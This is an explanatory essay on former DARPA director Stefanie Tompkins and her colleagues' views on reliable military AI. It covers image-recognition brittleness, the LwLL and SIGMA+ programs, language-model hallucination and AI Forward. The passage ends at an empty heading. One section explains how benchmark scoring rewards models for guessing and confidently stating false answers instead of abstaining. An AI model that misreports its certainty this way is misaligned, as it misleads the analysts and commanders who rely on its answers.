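# Stefanie Tompkins on trustworthy and reliable AI for national security

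## Who Stefanie Tompkins is and what she has said about AI

Stefanie Tompkins is an American geologist who directed the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds high-risk research for the US military, from March 2021 to January 2025. She earned a degree in geology and geophysics at Princeton in 1987 and served four years as an Army intelligence officer, leading a platoon in South Korea, according to Brook (2021) in *Rapid Research*, a profile for Brown University's alumni magazine. Her doctorate, from Brown, was on the composition of the Moon's crust. After about ten years at a defense contractor, she joined DARPA in 2007 as a program manager. Her projects there included navigation without GPS, according to DARPA's *Dr. Stefanie Tompkins*. She later ran the agency's Defense Sciences Office, left in 2018 for a research post at the Colorado School of Mines, and returned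 in 2021 as DARPA's 23rd director. The Colorado School of Mines appointed her provost, effective May 12, 2025.

As director, she argued that military and intelligence work needs more dependable AI than companies build for ordinary customers. She made parts of this argument in testimony, interviews and conference remarks, most of them brief and many mainly about other subjects, but she never set it out in full in a single speech or article.

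### What a DARPA director does

DARPA had just under 200 government employees in April 2022, Tompkins told senators in the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Hearing to Receive Testimony on the Department of Defense's Posture* (2022). It started about 50 programs a year, ended about as many, and had roughly 250 running at any time. It has no laboratories. Universities, companies and military labs do the research, and program managers, who stay four or five years, supply the ideas and oversee the work. "Outside research is DARPA's work," she said in a question-and-answer session in the University of South Florida's *Dr. Stefanie Tompkins, Director of DARPA, Speaks at USF*.

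DARPA's director sets the agency's direction, defends its work before Congress and answers to the Under Secretary of Defense for Research and Engineering. In an *On Point* interview with AFCEA, the armed forces communications association, Tompkins said her first priority was "ensuring DARPA stays DARPA", by which she meant that it should never become a top-down organization. She said DARPA hires program managers for short stints and gives them freedom in their work.

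If a DARPA program works, a military service or a company has to turn the result into equipment. Tompkins told the senators that about 23 percent of the efforts DARPA had tracked went nowhere, usually because the idea was "really crazy" and failed. Policymakers decide how weapons may be used, and she described DARPA's part as giving them information.

All this makes a DARPA program rather weak evidence of what Tompkins herself believed about AI. Someone else usually thought of the program, and it may be older than her directorship. AI Next, the agency's campaign of more than $2 billion in AI research, dates from September 2018, two and a half years before she took over. By April 2022 DARPA had more than 39 programs trying to advance AI and over 60 more applying it, according to her written statement for the same hearing, *Accelerating Innovation for the Warfighter* (Tompkins, 2022). One person's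 theory of AI probably didn't run through all of them. She also expected some of her bets to fail, so funding an approach didn't mean she thought it would work. A program does show that the agency she led thought a problem was real and worth funding.

### Her position and its terms

The position has four parts, and she is on record in her own words for only two of them.

Tompkins has said that military conditions differ from commercial ones and that current AI systems fall short. In KPMG's *Thinking differently driving innovation at DARPA*, a 2023 interview for company directors, she said, "National security needs don't always align with industry needs." She made both points in her 2022 statement, writing that models companies train on commercial data fail on defense problems and listing the "robustness and reliability of AI systems" among DARPA's research aims.

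The point about the cost of errors comes mostly from her colleagues. Axios' *AI and the implications for U.S. defense* (2024) describes an event where Matt Turek, deputy director of DARPA's Information Innovation Office, spoke of AI that one can "bet your life on". He was thinking particularly of recommendations to troops in life-or-death situations, according to the Department of Defense's *DARPA Aims to Develop AI, Autonomy Applications Warfighters Can Trust*. In a talk that DARPA released as a podcast, Kathleen Fisher, who directed the same office, described its goal as systems that people can trust with their lives "and not be foolish to do so". Tompkins has not made this point about AI in any published statement. The closest statement in the 2022 hearing came from a fellow witness, Michael Brown of the Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology for the military. He said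 that testing sets the pace for new software "because there are big consequences of making mistakes".

The remaining demand is for measurement. Turek made it explicitly in FedScoop's *DARPA's Matthew Turek on tackling cyber threats with AI language models*, arguing that current benchmarks, the fixed sets of test tasks that developers use to score AI systems, often fail to predict real-world performance. Tompkins made a very similar point about quantum computers in Florida. She thought the field had plenty of excitement but lacked "benchmarks, or yardsticks" for telling whether a machine that engineers can really build would solve a useful problem. Her point extends easily to AI, and she may well have made that connection, but not in any published text.

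Brittleness is the tendency of an AI system to work well on familiar inputs but fail abruptly on slightly different ones. For example, a program that reliably finds trucks in clear photographs might miss the same truck when there is dust on the lens. A large language model is an AI system that learns to process and produce language from very large amounts of text. A hallucination is a false statement that such a model presents as fact. Someone who asks it which regulation governs fuel storage may get a paragraph number that does not exist. Assurance is evidence, from testing or proof, that a system will behave within stated limits under stated conditions. If test flights show a drone landing within two meters of its mark in winds of up to 40 kilometers an hour, they provide assurance for those winds but not for a storm.

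### The public record

Tompkins's testimony is the most formal part of the record. She appeared by video before a Senate subcommittee on April 13, 2021, a month into the job, according to the transcript in the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Department of Defense Appropriations for Fiscal Year 2022* (2021). Her written statement of April 2022 contains her most specific published account of why AI fails in military use. In her spoken remarks that afternoon, she mentioned AI only once, as an aid to testing other technology. The senators wanted to discuss hypersonic missiles, microchips and hiring.

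Most of the other print sources are interviews. Brook's profile is from November 2021, the KPMG interview, which includes a question about ChatGPT, is from 2023, and the Florida answers are from September 2023. The AFCEA interview is undated but is probably from the end of 2023, because she mentions the Biden administration's executive order on AI and refers to DARPA's 2022 conferences as "last year". Her May 2022 talk is covered by a summary from the host's staff rather than a transcript.

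In March 2024, Tompkins said of the AI competition with China that "it's never as simple as ahead or behind" (Mitchell, 2024, *DARPA director cites U.S. advantages in AI race with China*). She acknowledged that the Chinese government has "vast data" on its citizens, but counted the separate roles of government and private companies as an American strength. In July she spoke at more length about the unpredictable consequences of AI.

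Several of her longer appearances survive as recordings:

- a geology podcast of June 2023, PlanetGeo's *A Geologist in National Defense*, mostly about geoscience and careers;
- her Tampa keynote of September 2023, which the university's security institute issued that November as the Global and National Security Institute's *Dr. Stefanie Tomkins, DARPA Director, Keynote Remarks from GNSI Tampa Summit 2* (2023);
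- an interview of March 21, 2024 on AI's impact on society and the future of military technology, in The Washington Post's *DARPA Director Stefanie Tompkins and Open AI's Anna Makanju* (2024);
- a conversation at a technology summit, which Defense One (2024) put out on July 2;
- a keynote to the hacker conference DEF CON 32, Tompkins's *If Existing Cyber Vulns Magically Disappeared, What Next*, on a future without today's software flaws;
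- the Special Competitive Studies Project's *Dr. Stefanie Tompkins on the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency*, a podcast episode that came out before January 29, 2025, judging by the episode list of NatSec Tech.

AI was the announced subject of the Washington Post conversation in particular, so if a point is missing from the printed record, that is only weak evidence that she never raised it.

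Since leaving office she has been a university administrator. She also sits on the boards of a quantum technology hub and the RAND Corporation, a policy research institute, according to NCWIT's *Stefanie Tompkins*. She has no known public remarks on AI from this period, so her known views only cover systems up to about 2024.

### Ethics, misuse and consequences nobody foresaw

In print, Tompkins discussed the ethics of technology earlier and more often than the reliability of AI. She told Brook in 2021 that no technology is inherently evil, because everything depends on how it is used. Her examples were mustard gas, a weapon that led to chemotherapy, and the internet, which began as a research network and led to social media and its unintended harms.

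DARPA's label for thinking about such things in advance is ELSI, the ethical, legal and societal implications of a technology. Her talk of May 26, 2022, which NSI's *DARPA Director Stefanie Tompkins Kick-off for the New SMA Series* (2022) summarizes, applied it to neurotechnology, meaning devices that act on the brain and nerves, such as artificial limbs that restore sensation. AI was not the subject. But she said that researchers must consider the implications of every new technology, non-lethal ones included, since people have used even well-meant inventions to commit atrocities. She passed on a committee's four recommendations:

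- deal with ELSI throughout a program's life;
- state concerns about the technology's use publicly;
- review regularly for known and emerging issues;
- keep engaging with the public.

These habits are sensible, but none of them is a rule for when to stop a program. The process she described also included accepting and managing a technology's risks and speeding up its development.

She explicitly linked ethics to speed in Tampa in September 2023, at a summit on the future and ethics of uncrewed and autonomous warfare. She said DARPA builds ELSI into its programs from start to finish, a practice she called "DevEthOps" (a play on DevOps, the practice of developing and running software as one job). She claimed that "rather than slowing us down, it enables faster progress to a better solution". That is plausible, since engineers can usually address an objection more easily during design than after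 they have built the system. But in the published answer she didn't name a program in which this had happened.

Someone there also asked her whether autonomous warfare was a good thing, and where the human should end and the machine begin. She did not say where, but replied that DARPA was exploring the implications of autonomous systems so that it could inform the leaders who have to decide. The reply fits her office, which has no authority over the question, but it leaves her own opinion of autonomous weapons unknown. One example of this work is In the Moment (ITM), a program on which DARPA had ELSI advisers as well as research teams working on how to align autonomous decision-making tools with human decision-makers.

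Tompkins gave her fullest printed answer on the misuse of AI to AFCEA, which had asked what technologies pose the greatest threat. She said that any technology can serve good or bad ends and that "the greatest threats arise where the greatest uncertainty plays out", and she gave AI as an example. Her concern extended beyond hostile states to the damage AI could do through its effects on society and by upending "economic assumptions". In the same answer, she said that AI "promises immense benefits" and pointed to DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, a contest to build AI that finds and fixes flaws in the software behind critical infrastructure.

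The idea that threat follows uncertainty looks wrong as a general rule, because nuclear arsenals are very dangerous and fairly well understood. It makes more sense coming from the head of an agency whose mission is to prevent technological surprise, since dangers that everyone already understands are mostly the responsibility of others.

DefenseScoop's *DARPA moves to mitigate possible unintended consequences of AI* (2024) reports from a meeting called NATO to the Future that by July 2024 Tompkins was saying the unintended consequences of generative AI (systems that produce content such as text and images) were still too uncertain to speculate about. She compared AI with ARPANET, the DARPA computer network that preceded the internet. She said the people around ARPANET foresaw a remarkable amount, including, she thought, online computer games. "But they never imagined social media," or what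 people would do with it. Their foresight was useful, but it missed something that turned out to matter enormously, and presumably nobody at the time could have told what they had right and what they had missed.

She therefore wanted ELSI to give policymakers better information. Researchers in a program should ask what their technology would do in a very complex system if it succeeded, and should find out what policymakers will need to know. Otherwise, she argued, policymakers are stuck with "really extreme answers", either enjoying the technology as it comes or banning it, "when you need subtlety and nuance that we don't have". In an invented example, officials who know that a target-recognition program fails in fog can allow it only in clear weather, instead of having to choose between allowing it everywhere and forbidding it.

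If the consequences of generative AI are too uncertain to speculate about, a program may have little useful to tell legislators about them. Tompkins gave little detail at the event, but she seems to have hoped for partial knowledge, enough to open up some middle options. Her account of the internet's history suggests another limit. She told KPMG that DARPA demonstrated the connections, the National Science Foundation then scaled the network up, and the internet as people know it arrived only when policymakers let it expand freely. The choices that led to social media came long after DARPA's part was over, so any advice from the original program would have had to last through both later stages.

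The uncertainty in the ARPANET story is about the consequences of a technology that worked. The harms of social media came from a network that did roughly what its engineers intended, and Tompkins accordingly framed ELSI as a matter of understanding "the implications of success". An image-recognition program that misses the truck has a more basic problem. It fails at its task, and thinking about the implications of success will not reveal that failure.

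## Commercial image recognition on military data

Tompkins's most specific complaint about current AI was about software that recognizes things in images and sound. In her written statement of April 6, 2022 to a Senate Armed Services subcommittee, she said that companies had built large sets of labelled data, which are training examples that people have marked with the right answer. But she wrote that models trained on this data "fail" when applied to defense and intelligence problems.

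Tompkins explained that military data is often "degraded and noisy". The people in the images and audio aren't cooperating, so they don't face the camera or speak up for the microphone. Some of the material comes from seized media, which might include a cracked phone with half its files damaged. The sensors also differ from commercial ones. A thermal camera, for example, records heat, so a truck with a warm engine looks very different from the same truck in an ordinary photo.

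She named no model, test or failure rate, and "fail" could mean anything from slightly worse to useless. Her statement also repeats, almost word for word, a line about companies having "harvested and created large sets of labeled data" from DARPA's *Learning with Less Labels (LwLL)* (2018), a call for research proposals. She presumably agreed with it, but the agency held this view before she became director.

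Tompkins did not repeat the complaint aloud, according to the Senate Armed Services Committee's transcript. But when asked how fast an innovation could reach troops, she recalled commercial technology for traumatic brain injuries that "was not quite what we needed" and was ready to deploy after a year of adaptation. Michael Brown of the Defense Innovation Unit, testifying with her, told the senators that 11 of the Pentagon's 14 critical technologies were commercial and that the Pentagon should buy them faster. Both can be right if a commercial model is a starting point, though much then depends on how much it costs to adapt.

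### How a change in the data breaks a model

A distribution shift is a difference between the data used to train or test a system and the data it receives in use. This difference makes the system brittle in a fairly mechanical way.

Take a program that learns to find trucks in photographs. During training it receives a photograph, computes a score for each label it knows, and compares the result with the label a person gave. An optimization procedure then adjusts the model's internal numbers to bring down the average error, which is

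(1/n) × [error on photo 1 + error on photo 2 + … + error on photo n].

Every term in that sum comes from the training photographs. These include no thermal images or views from directly overhead, so the procedure does not prepare the model for either.

The model therefore learns whatever features separate trucks from other things in those photographs. Some are parts of the truck, such as wheels, while others only tend to appear with trucks, such as asphalt and the crisp edges that a good lens gives. Test photographs from the same source share these features, so the model scores well. In a drone image of a truck on a desert track, the wheels are out of sight, there is no asphalt, and dust has softened the edges. The model still classifies the image using the features that remain, and it may well label the truck "rock" without any sign that something is wrong.

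The failure can be abrupt because the program has to turn a score into a decision. Suppose it reports a truck whenever the score is above 0.5, and trucks in clear photographs score between 0.6 and 0.8. The program still finds every truck when thin dust lowers the scores by 0.05, but it finds none when thicker dust lowers them by 0.35, because even the highest score is then below 0.5.

An enemy has good reason to cause such shifts. Valerie Browning, who directed DARPA's Defense Sciences Office, called machine-learning AI "inherently brittle" in Inside Cybersecurity's *DARPA official*. She added that people can easily spoof it, intentionally or not.

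Wildlife cameras provide a civilian test of this problem, since animals don't cooperate with the photographer either. *Active and Incremental Learning with Weak Supervision* (2020) tested a detector that recognized the categories in PASCAL VOC, a standard collection of everyday photographs, by matching those categories to the species in front of the cameras. The detector was right on 66.5 percent of 5,000 test images, but on only 25.4 percent of those that contained an animal. Only 37.8 percent of the images in the full dataset contained one. If the test images had the same mix, the detector was right on about 91 percent of the images without animals, and these must have accounted for most of its correct answers.

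Some of the failure may come from the rough match between categories and species rather than from the cameras. Expert labels from the new setting raised accuracy on the pictures with animals to 42.6 percent after just 32 images, and to 58.5 percent in an experiment that used 512. The first few labels helped much more than the later ones, and the final accuracy was still poor.

Getting those labels is harder for the military than for a company. Companies often pay large numbers of strangers online to label pictures, but an agency can't do that with secret pictures. DARPA estimated in its call for proposals that labelling proprietary or sensitive data can cost 100 times as much and take 50 times as long. At those rates, a set that a company could label in a week for $10,000 would take almost a year and cost $1 million. DARPA also said that, for many problems, adapting a model to a new environment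 takes nearly as many labels as training one from scratch. According to the program's announcement by DARPA (2018), a new microphone or a room with different acoustics may mean retraining a speech recognition system on an entirely new data set. A military that keeps changing its sensors and locations would have to pay for new labels repeatedly.

### Learning with Less Labels

Tompkins presented the senators with a remedy called Learning with Less Labels (LwLL), a program DARPA had announced in July 2018. The program sought algorithms that would cut the labels needed to train a model by a factor of a million and adapt an existing model to new conditions with roughly 100 labelled examples. A separate group of researchers was to prove mathematically the minimum number of labels a given problem requires.

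Although the program called for fewer labels, its rules allowed an algorithm to use unlimited unlabelled data, build on existing models that DARPA had approved, and choose which examples to label. HRL Laboratories, one of the contractors, compared its approach to a child who has only ever seen horses but recognizes a zebra after hearing that zebras look like striped horses. The child already knows a lot about horses, so she doesn't need a labelled example of a zebra.

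*TAGLETS* (2021) describes a system that combines a few labelled images with unlabelled ones and with auxiliary data from other sources. The system significantly outperformed rival methods, but it didn't account for the domain of the auxiliary data, which its developers acknowledged could be an obstacle. Training on images of horses helps a system recognise zebras, but it's less clear that training on holiday snapshots helps with thermal images.

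Tompkins reported that LwLL researchers had already shown a technique that needed 1,000 times less labelled data "with only 10% degradation in accuracy". The arithmetic depends on where one starts:

| Labels needed at the start | After a 1,000-fold cut | After a millionfold cut |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 1,000 | 1 |
| 1 billion | 1 million | 1,000 |

Wade Shen, the program manager who started LwLL, used the first row. He said in a news item by Daigle (2018) that what takes a million images today "would require just one image in the future". The call for proposals used the second row, putting the usual requirement at one to ten billion labels. Its final targets were accordingly more modest than Shen's single image, at 1,000 labels to train a system that classifies objects and 100 to train one that also locates them in the picture. The result Tompkins reported would reduce a requirement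 of a million labels to 1,000, which an agency's own cleared staff could plausibly produce in a few days.

The "10%" loss could mean ten percentage points or a tenth of the model's accuracy. The difference is small for a model that starts at 90 percent accuracy, which would fall to 80 or 81 percent, but larger for one that starts at 50 percent, which would fall to 40 or 45. Counting errors is more useful. The model that starts at 90 percent goes from 10 mistakes per 100 images to 19 or 20, so its mistakes roughly double on either reading. An analyst who uses the program to sort photographs before looking at them might gladly accept this, but someone who relies on it to tell an ambulance from a missile launcher shouldn't.

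DARPA's target for the program's first phase was also a 1,000-fold cut in labels, with "minimal performance loss". In 2018, it planned to measure training on ImageNet, a public collection of ordinary photographs, and had not yet chosen the data for the adaptation tests. Tompkins wrote that researchers had used "real-world examples", which she did not name, and that DARPA was already sharing the technique with partners in the Defense Department. If the examples were mostly public photographs, the result shows that training can require fewer labels, but it is only indirect evidence that the technique works on data from seized phones and military sensors.

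LwLL has since ended. DARPA's web page for the program, *Learning with Less Labeling*, marks it as complete and repeats the goals but gives no results. A March 2023 summary by the Pentagon's operational test office, DOT&E's *Learning with Less Labeling* (2023), also repeats the goals without results, but describes the work as still under way. One participant wrote in *darpa lwll* (2021) that the team's performance in the first phase had won it a place in the second, but gave no scores. The figure Tompkins gave the Senate is an interim one, and these accounts don't show whether anyone reached the millionfold goal.

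### SIGMA+ and the problem of false alarms

Her other example was SIGMA+, a DARPA program to warn authorities of chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive attacks. In 2021 it finished a three-month pilot with the Indianapolis police. Researchers put chemical and biological sensors in several police vehicles, measured the normal background over a large part of the region, and used AI-supported algorithms to pick out simulants (harmless stand-ins for dangerous chemicals) against it. Tompkins wrote that nuisance alarms fell by 75 percent.

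The researchers addressed distribution shift sensibly by taking measurements in Indianapolis rather than assuming that a detector tuned in a laboratory would work there. But other cities have different factories and air, and three months of measurements don't cover a year's weather. Tompkins listed tests in other metropolitan regions as a next step.

False alarms matter here because real attacks are rare. Suppose a fleet of police cars produces 20 false alarms a day and the city suffers one real attack in ten years. Officers would respond to about 73,000 false alarms for each attack. A 75 percent cut would leave five a day, or about 18,000 per attack, and an officer who had answered a few hundred would still reasonably assume that the next one had a harmless cause, such as cleaning fluid. If the fleet had started at four false alarms a month, the same cut would leave one a month, and officers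 could take each one seriously. Tompkins gave the percentage but no starting rate, so the figure doesn't show whether the police would trust the system.

She also gave no figure for missed threats. Making a detector less sensitive reduces nuisance alarms, but it can also cause the detector to miss more attacks. For example, if a detector caught 90 of 100 test releases, and its operators raised the alarm threshold until nuisance alarms fell by 75 percent and it caught only 60, they could report the same success as Indianapolis. Measuring the background is a better method because it can in principle reduce nuisance alarms without missing more attacks, which Tompkins said was the aim. Judging whether it worked requires figures for both nuisance alarms and missed threats, and preferably some evidence that real agents produce sensor readings like those from the simulants.

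### AI Next and the "third wave"

Tompkins presented both programs as examples of AI Next, DARPA's research campaign of more than $2 billion. The campaign funded existing programs as well as new ones, so it could include LwLL, which was announced two months earlier. For comparison, DARPA requested $412 million for AI in fiscal 2023, about a tenth of its total request, according to C4ISRNET's *DARPA budget request seeks to bolster ‘critical’ defense technologies*.

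The campaign is based on a history of AI in three waves. In the first, programmers wrote rules by hand, such as "a truck has wheels and a cargo bed". In the second, programs learned statistical patterns from examples, which causes the trouble with labels and shifting data. DARPA hoped that a third wave would bring "contextual adaptation". A third-wave program might detect that a dust storm has started and use the earlier sighting of a truck driving into it to interpret the blurred shape. The campaign also funded feasibility projects of up to $1 million and 18 months each. By April 2022 DARPA had made 244 such awards on more than 37 topics, which had led to at least two larger research investments.

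Neither of her two examples is clearly third-wave AI. LwLL was meant to reduce the labeled data that second-wave learning needs, though it also aimed at adapting to new conditions, which is closer to the third wave. In SIGMA+, as she described it, researchers studied the context and customized the algorithms to fit. Both may be good programs, but the remedies she could cite in 2022 were mostly improvements to statistical learning.

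### What large pretrained models changed

Since then, the usual way of building an image-recognition system has changed. Slides from the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) describe training a specialized model on labelled data as the "old paradigm". In the newer one, developers train a very large model on huge amounts of unlabelled data and then adapt it to particular tasks, which is close to what LwLL's rules encouraged. The change considerably weakens Tompkins's complaint, because a model already trained on most kinds of ordinary photograph needs few or no new labels to recognize ordinary things.

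*Roboflow100-VL* (2025), a large collection of tests for models that handle both pictures and text, supports this for the truck in a clear photograph. Such models find cars, trucks and pedestrians very well without task-specific training, but they struggle with kinds of object and imaging that are rare in their training data. *Roboflow100-VL* proposes giving the model what a human labeller would get, a few example pictures and a detailed written description. This takes far fewer than millions of labels, but the need for it means that a model trained only on internet data isn't enough.

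Pretrained models can also do some of the labelling. *Auto-Labeling Data for Object Detection* (2025) compares machine-made labels with human ones. The two agree best on common objects such as people, and differ more on datasets that include many rare objects. But for bears, toasters and hair driers, all infrequent in one of the datasets, the most accurate detectors were trained on machine-made labels. Machine labelling could be very valuable to an agency with secret images, because the program can run on a secure network and needs no clearance, but it seems to work most dependably on common objects, which need it least.

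Both studies are from mid-2025, and models have improved a lot since, so some of these weaknesses have probably shrunk. The studies are also more relevant to unfamiliar images than to degraded ones. A model could get better at recognizing a strange object in a sharp picture without getting better at recognizing a truck behind heavy static, or vice versa. Of the reasons Tompkins gave, this newer evidence best supports the difference in sensors. Her claim that commercial models fail on military data is now too broad. It would be fairer to say that they become less reliable as the data becomes less like data from the internet.

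An agency can't tell from a model's score on public photographs how much its own images differ from them. It has to run the model on its own images and compare the answers with correct ones, so it needs some labelled data for testing even if the model needs none for training.

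## Large language models and invented facts

An image-recognition program errs by choosing the wrong label from its list. A large language model can make more kinds of errors because it composes its own text. It can cite a report that doesn't exist or credit a real general with a speech he never gave, and these false statements read as smoothly as the true sentences around them.

No known published text quotes Tompkins on hallucination. Her closest printed comment on whether language models suit military work is a general remark to KPMG about national security and industry needs. Her July 2024 remark about generative AI concerns what people will do with the technology, not whether its answers are true. If she discussed hallucination anywhere, it was most likely in her recorded conversations with The Washington Post, Defense One and NatSec Tech, which released its episode on January 15, 2025,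 in her final month as director.

Tompkins's 2022 argument about images explains part of why language models invent facts. She blamed the gap between commercial training data and military data, and language models have that gap too. They learn largely from the internet, and her colleague Matt Turek pointed out in *The DARPA Perspective on AI and Autonomy at the DOD* (2024), the transcript of an event at the Washington think tank CSIS, that government holdings such as satellite imagery are mostly not online. A model therefore has the least training data on the subjects an intelligence agency is most likely to ask about. But the data gap can't be the whole explanation, because language models also invent facts about ordinary subjects when the question is clear and the text is clean.

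### Where her colleagues drew the line

Turek made the fullest case against relying on commercial language models. According to Luckenbaugh in *DARPA Hosts Workshops To Develop 'Trustworthy AI'*, he said in spring 2023 that current commercial systems could probably handle "low-risk decision-making", such as generating text and documents. For mission-critical decisions, he said, the Defense Department can't tolerate failures and must be able to predict how a system will respond. His example was summarizing a large body of intelligence reporting. Models had added information that wasn't in the material and cited scientific papers that didn't exist, which he said would be "fraud" in intelligence analysis.

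"Fraud" is too strong a word if fraud requires intent, but the comparison is useful. Colleagues of an analyst who invents a source stop trusting her and recheck her old work, whereas users of a program that invents one often correct only that sentence and carry on.

A year later, at the CSIS event, Turek accepted that language models could help automate bureaucratic processes. He called this "a far cry" from making a life-or-death decision, or even a recommendation that a person then has to accept or reject. Including recommendations makes his position much stricter, because it means he didn't think putting a person at the end of the process was enough. He also thought companies had little reason to solve the problem, because they want to reach many customers quickly and can start wherever their products work. The military has less choice, because an adversary may force it to use AI somewhere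 difficult.

Kathleen Fisher, Turek's superior at DARPA, said in March 2024 that hallucination could be "a really big problem" for national security, though not necessarily for other applications. GovCon Wire's *DARPA’s Kathleen Fisher On The Promise and Pitfalls of AI* also reports that she said researchers had not yet found a lasting way to control the models.

The line between low and high risk is hard to apply, and summarizing falls on both sides of it. In DefenseScoop's *How DARPA’s AI Forward program seeks ‘new directions’*, Turek said that GPT-4, then OpenAI's latest model, might be appropriate for summarizing the department's documentation, but he counted intelligence summaries as critical. Both views are reasonable, because the risk depends on how someone uses the summary. A mistake about travel policy might lose someone a hotel booking, while a mistake about where scouts saw mines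 could kill a patrol. A summary made for a low-risk purpose can also be reused for a high-risk one. A clerk might use a model to condense a year of maintenance logs for the files, and an officer might later use that summary to decide which helicopters are fit to fly. The officer would then be relying on a language model for most of a task that nobody would have approved it to do.

### Why language models invent facts

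As Turek explained at CSIS, a language model learns by predicting the next token, which is a word or part of a word. It assigns a probability to each possible next token, and training works much as it does for image recognition, except that the text supplies the right answer. Some researchers hope that a model has to build an accurate picture of the world to keep improving at prediction. In 2024, Turek considered that an unproven hypothesis and was skeptical that this approach would lead all the way to human-level intelligence.

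Language models learn some things much better than others from predicting text. Spelling and grammar follow patterns that appear millions of times in the training text, but the number of the paragraph that governs fuel storage follows no pattern and may appear only once or twice. After training on thousands of regulations, a model can produce a number in the right format but may not reliably predict which number is correct. Suppose it gives "4-2" a probability of 30 percent and spreads the rest over a dozen other numbers. If it writes the most probable one, the reference will look official but be wrong 70 percent of the time, and nothing in the sentence will show the reader how likely it was to be wrong.

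Developers can train the model to write "I don't know" instead, but the usual way of scoring models discourages this. Many benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank. For example, two models might each know the answers to 600 of 1,000 questions. One leaves the other 400 blank and scores 600 with no false statements. The other guesses on those 400, gets 30 percent of them right, and scores 720 with 280 false statements. A developer who picks whichever version scores higher will keep picking the one that guesses.

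Deducting points for wrong answers changes the result. If each wrong answer costs one point, the guesser falls to 440 and the cautious model stays at 600. More generally, if a wrong answer costs k points, a guess is worth making only when

probability of being right > k / (k + 1).

If a wrong answer loses no points, any guess is worth making. If it loses one point, the model should answer only when it is more than 50 percent sure, and if it loses nine, only when it is more than 90 percent sure. An office that uses a model for first drafts could choose a small deduction, and one that uses it to brief commanders could choose a large one. The deduction puts a number on Turek's distinction between low-risk and critical work. This suggests that the same commercial model might serve one office well and another badly, partly because its developer tuned it to a scoring rule that neither office chose.

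Even with a better rule, the model needs a good sense of how sure it is, or it will withhold answers it knows and state answers it doesn't know. It also needs to answer often enough to be useful, because it could avoid hallucinating by replying "I don't know" to every question.

Supplying the documents also helps, because the model can then read the paragraph number instead of recalling it. But Turek complained that models added things to intelligence summaries that weren't in the material they were given, so supplying the documents reduces the problem without removing it.

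Models have become much more accurate since Turek and Fisher spoke. The benefit depends on the length of the document as well as the error rate. The table assumes a report with 50 factual statements, each with the same independent chance of being false.

| Chance that a statement is false | Chance that the report contains at least one false statement |
|---|---|
| 10% | over 99% |
| 1% | about 40% |
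| 0.1% | about 5% |

The errors probably cluster in reports on obscure subjects, so fewer reports would contain errors, but those that did would contain several. Even so, a model that is right 99 percent of the time can produce many reports with a false statement, and whether that matters depends on which statement is false.

### AI Forward

DARPA's most direct response during Tompkins's directorship was AI Forward, an initiative to find new research directions for trustworthy AI. Turek told DefenseScoop that the agency conceived it before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022.

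Turek explained the aim by comparing AI with bridges. Engineers know what load a bridge must carry, divide the problem into parts, and use standards to choose beams that will hold. AI developers, he said, work more like someone who builds a bridge, drives trucks over it to see whether it falls down, and rebuilds it differently if it does. DARPA's *Reimagining the future of artificial intelligence for national security* accordingly lists foundational theory and AI engineering among the research that trustworthy systems need, along with work on how people and AI cooperate.

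The agency held one workshop online in June 2023 and another in Boston from July 31 to August 2. About 200 people from companies, universities and government took part. Government AI experts chose them from written applications. Turek expected to accept 25 to 30 percent, which implies about 700 or 800 applicants. Fisher described the results in DARPA's *AI Forward Recap Q&A* (2023). Participants wrote down roughly 800 ideas, many of them overlapping, narrowed them to 35, and then produced three-page white papers and ten-minute videos. By October 2023 DARPA was on track to launch three AI Explorations (18-month feasibility projects), one more than planned.

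The most popular themes were aligning AI with human intentions, describing social norms and values, and defending against people who turn values into weapons. These are surprisingly far from hallucination, but two other ideas that Fisher mentioned are more relevant. One was metacognition, a system's ability to reason about its own strengths and weaknesses. A model that did this well would leave a question blank when it couldn't answer reliably. The other was adding friction, so that people think carefully about what an AI tells them "instead of being lulled by its confident tone of voice".

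AI Forward was a way of choosing research, and its 35 ideas don't by themselves make any model more truthful. Fisher called the format "wildly successful", but the successes she described were lively discussions, new relationships and raw material for program managers.

### The cost of waiting

In November 2023 Kathleen Hicks, then the deputy secretary of defense, publicly expressed a view close to Turek's. She said that most commercial systems based on language models "aren't yet technically mature enough to comply with our ethical AI principles", according to ExecutiveGov. Compliance was required for operational use. Some Defense Department units had built their own models and were testing them under human supervision.

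Fisher agreed about the weaknesses but worried about waiting. She wanted the government to "lean in", find out what current AI was good for, and work around its limits. Otherwise, she said, the United States risked falling far behind while its adversaries learned to use the models. She added that the government wouldn't understand the threats from AI until it used AI itself. Turek also warned that adversaries might deploy these systems much more quickly.

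Fisher makes a convincing case for trying the models, but a less convincing one for depending on them. An intelligence office could have a model summarize the same reports as its analysts for six months and compare the results, without letting anyone act on the model's summaries. The office would learn most of what Fisher wanted to know. The extra work would be expensive and the office would get no faster during the trial, but a hallucination would cause only some embarrassment.

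The argument about adversaries is stronger for some tasks than for others. Turek worried about automated disinformation and phishing (tricking people with fake messages). Phishing tolerates errors, because if a model writes 10,000 messages and 9,000 are badly wrong, the attacker still has 1,000 good ones. An army that puts an unreliable model in its command posts can't tolerate errors like that, and hurrying may harm it more than its enemy. So the United States has good reason to hurry its defenses against AI-written attacks, but much less reason to copy a rival that rushes AI into battlefield decisions.

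Caution also has drawbacks that are easy to overlook, because the alternative to a fallible model is a fallible and overworked person. Suppose 400 reports arrive overnight and an analyst has time to read 100. A model that reads all 400 and gets 2 percent of its statements wrong might well give the commander a better picture than she can, especially if the important report is among the 300 she had no time to read. The right comparison is between the office's errors with the model and its errors without it. Turek's requirement that critical systems not fail leaves out this comparison, and no human staff would meet that requirement either.

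After Tompkins left, the Defense Department pushed ahead with commercial models. In AI Now Institute's *Experts worry about transparency, unforeseen risks as DOD forges ahead*, Heidy Khlaaf, the institute's chief AI scientist, responds to new projects involving four of them. She argued from public information and the latest evaluation results that the models would probably not meet the usual defense thresholds for critical settings that support the military. She also considered commercial models a much greater safety and security threat than models built for military purposes.

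Her first argument would not rule out using the models for memos and budget drafts, and newer models may do better against the thresholds. Her complaint that the department had cut its operational test office in half is harder to answer. She took the cut as a signal for faster adoption without the rigorous checks that have existed since the 1980s. Even with better models, somebody has to find out which uses a model is good enough for, and a department that adopts faster needs more of this work. Hicks had made maturity a condition of use, but that condition has little effect if few people are left to test for it.

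### Whether human review is enough

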